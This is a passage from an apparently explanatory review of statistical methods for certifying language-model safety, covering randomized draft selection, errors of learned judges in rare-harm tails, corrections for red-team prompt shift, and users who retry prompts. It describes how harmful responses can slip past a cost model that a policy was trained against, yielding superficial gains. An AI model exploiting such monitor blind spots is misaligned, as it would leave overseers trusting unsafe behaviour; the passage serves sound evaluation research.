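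A company could avoid long products by randomizing a simpler decision. For example, the old system could write four drafts and show one at random. The company could then use the records to judge any new rule for choosing among four such drafts, with no weight above 4 however long the drafts are. A new model that writes different drafts would need a small trial with real users, because the company could not judge it from these records.

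### Judge errors in the tail

HC-RLHF trains its candidate model to lower the cost model's scores, then tests it with the same cost model. The test uses held-out prompts, but any harmful response that the cost model misclassifies as harmless will go undetected, as it did in training. Liu and colleagues warn that training against a learned score can produce improvements that are only superficial. A second judge, such as GPT-4, provides a partial check.

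Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for a judge's errors when the limit concerns a failure rate, as a quantile limit does. People label a small sample, which gives estimates of the judge's true positive rate (TPR, the share of harmful responses that it flags) and false positive rate (FPR, the share of harmless responses that it flags). If a fraction α of responses is harmful, the judge flags a fraction

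FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

of them. The model passes if the flagged share in a large sample is below this value by a margin that allows for sampling error in both samples.

The correction requires many human labels when harms are rare. Suppose that the judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and that the limit α is 1%. The judge then flags 5.85% of responses from a model at the limit and 5% from a model that never causes harm. The company must know the FPR very precisely to tell these rates apart. Under Feng and colleagues' formula, with 10,000 judged responses, δ = 0.05 and a known TPR, people must label about 2,200 harmless responses before the harmless model has an even chance of passing. If people judged the model's responses directly, it would pass after 299 labels with no harm found.

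The judge is more useful for common failures, and Feng and colleagues derive the conditions under which it does better than human labels alone. The judge's true positive rate is also hard to estimate for rare harms, because only about 22 of 2,200 responses from a model at the 1% limit would be harmful.

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) notes that judge errors affect CVaR more than the mean, because CVaR can give a single bad outcome up to 1/α times its usual weight. Missed harms are more dangerous than false alarms, because they make an unsafe model look acceptable. If 1% of responses have a harm of 100, the rest have none, and the judge scores half of the harmful responses as 0, the measured CVaR at α = 0.05 falls from 20 to 10.

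### Users who differ from the test prompts

HC-RLHF, Conformal Policy Control and the filter of Chen and colleagues all assume that future prompts resemble the test prompts. Zollo and colleagues tested a correction for a known change in the prompts. They had 40,000 scored responses to ordinary messages and 38,961 unscored messages from a red team, people who deliberately try to elicit harmful responses. They used a classifier to estimate how much more common each kind of message was in the red-team set. They then used rejection sampling to select ordinary messages to match that set, and adjusted for errors in the estimates.

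| Median toxicity for red-team messages | |
|---|---|
| Upper bound without the correction | 0.00078 |
| Upper bound with the correction | 0.01541 |
| Measured value | 0.00083 |

The ordinary bound was slightly too low, and the corrected bound was nearly 19 times the measured value. Such a loose bound is tolerable here because both it and the measured value are tiny. A limit on the tail would be harder to meet because the correction shifts the whole CDF, and a shift that hardly affects the median can cover most of the worst 1%. The correction also requires ordinary messages that resemble the attacks, so it cannot account for a new kind of attack with no counterpart in the scored data.

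If a model gives a dangerous answer to some prompt once in 1,000 attempts, that prompt hardly affects the 99th percentile, but someone who submits it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting that answer at least once. A company could allow for persistent users by scoring each user's session by its worst response, provided the test data include sessions from people who keep trying.
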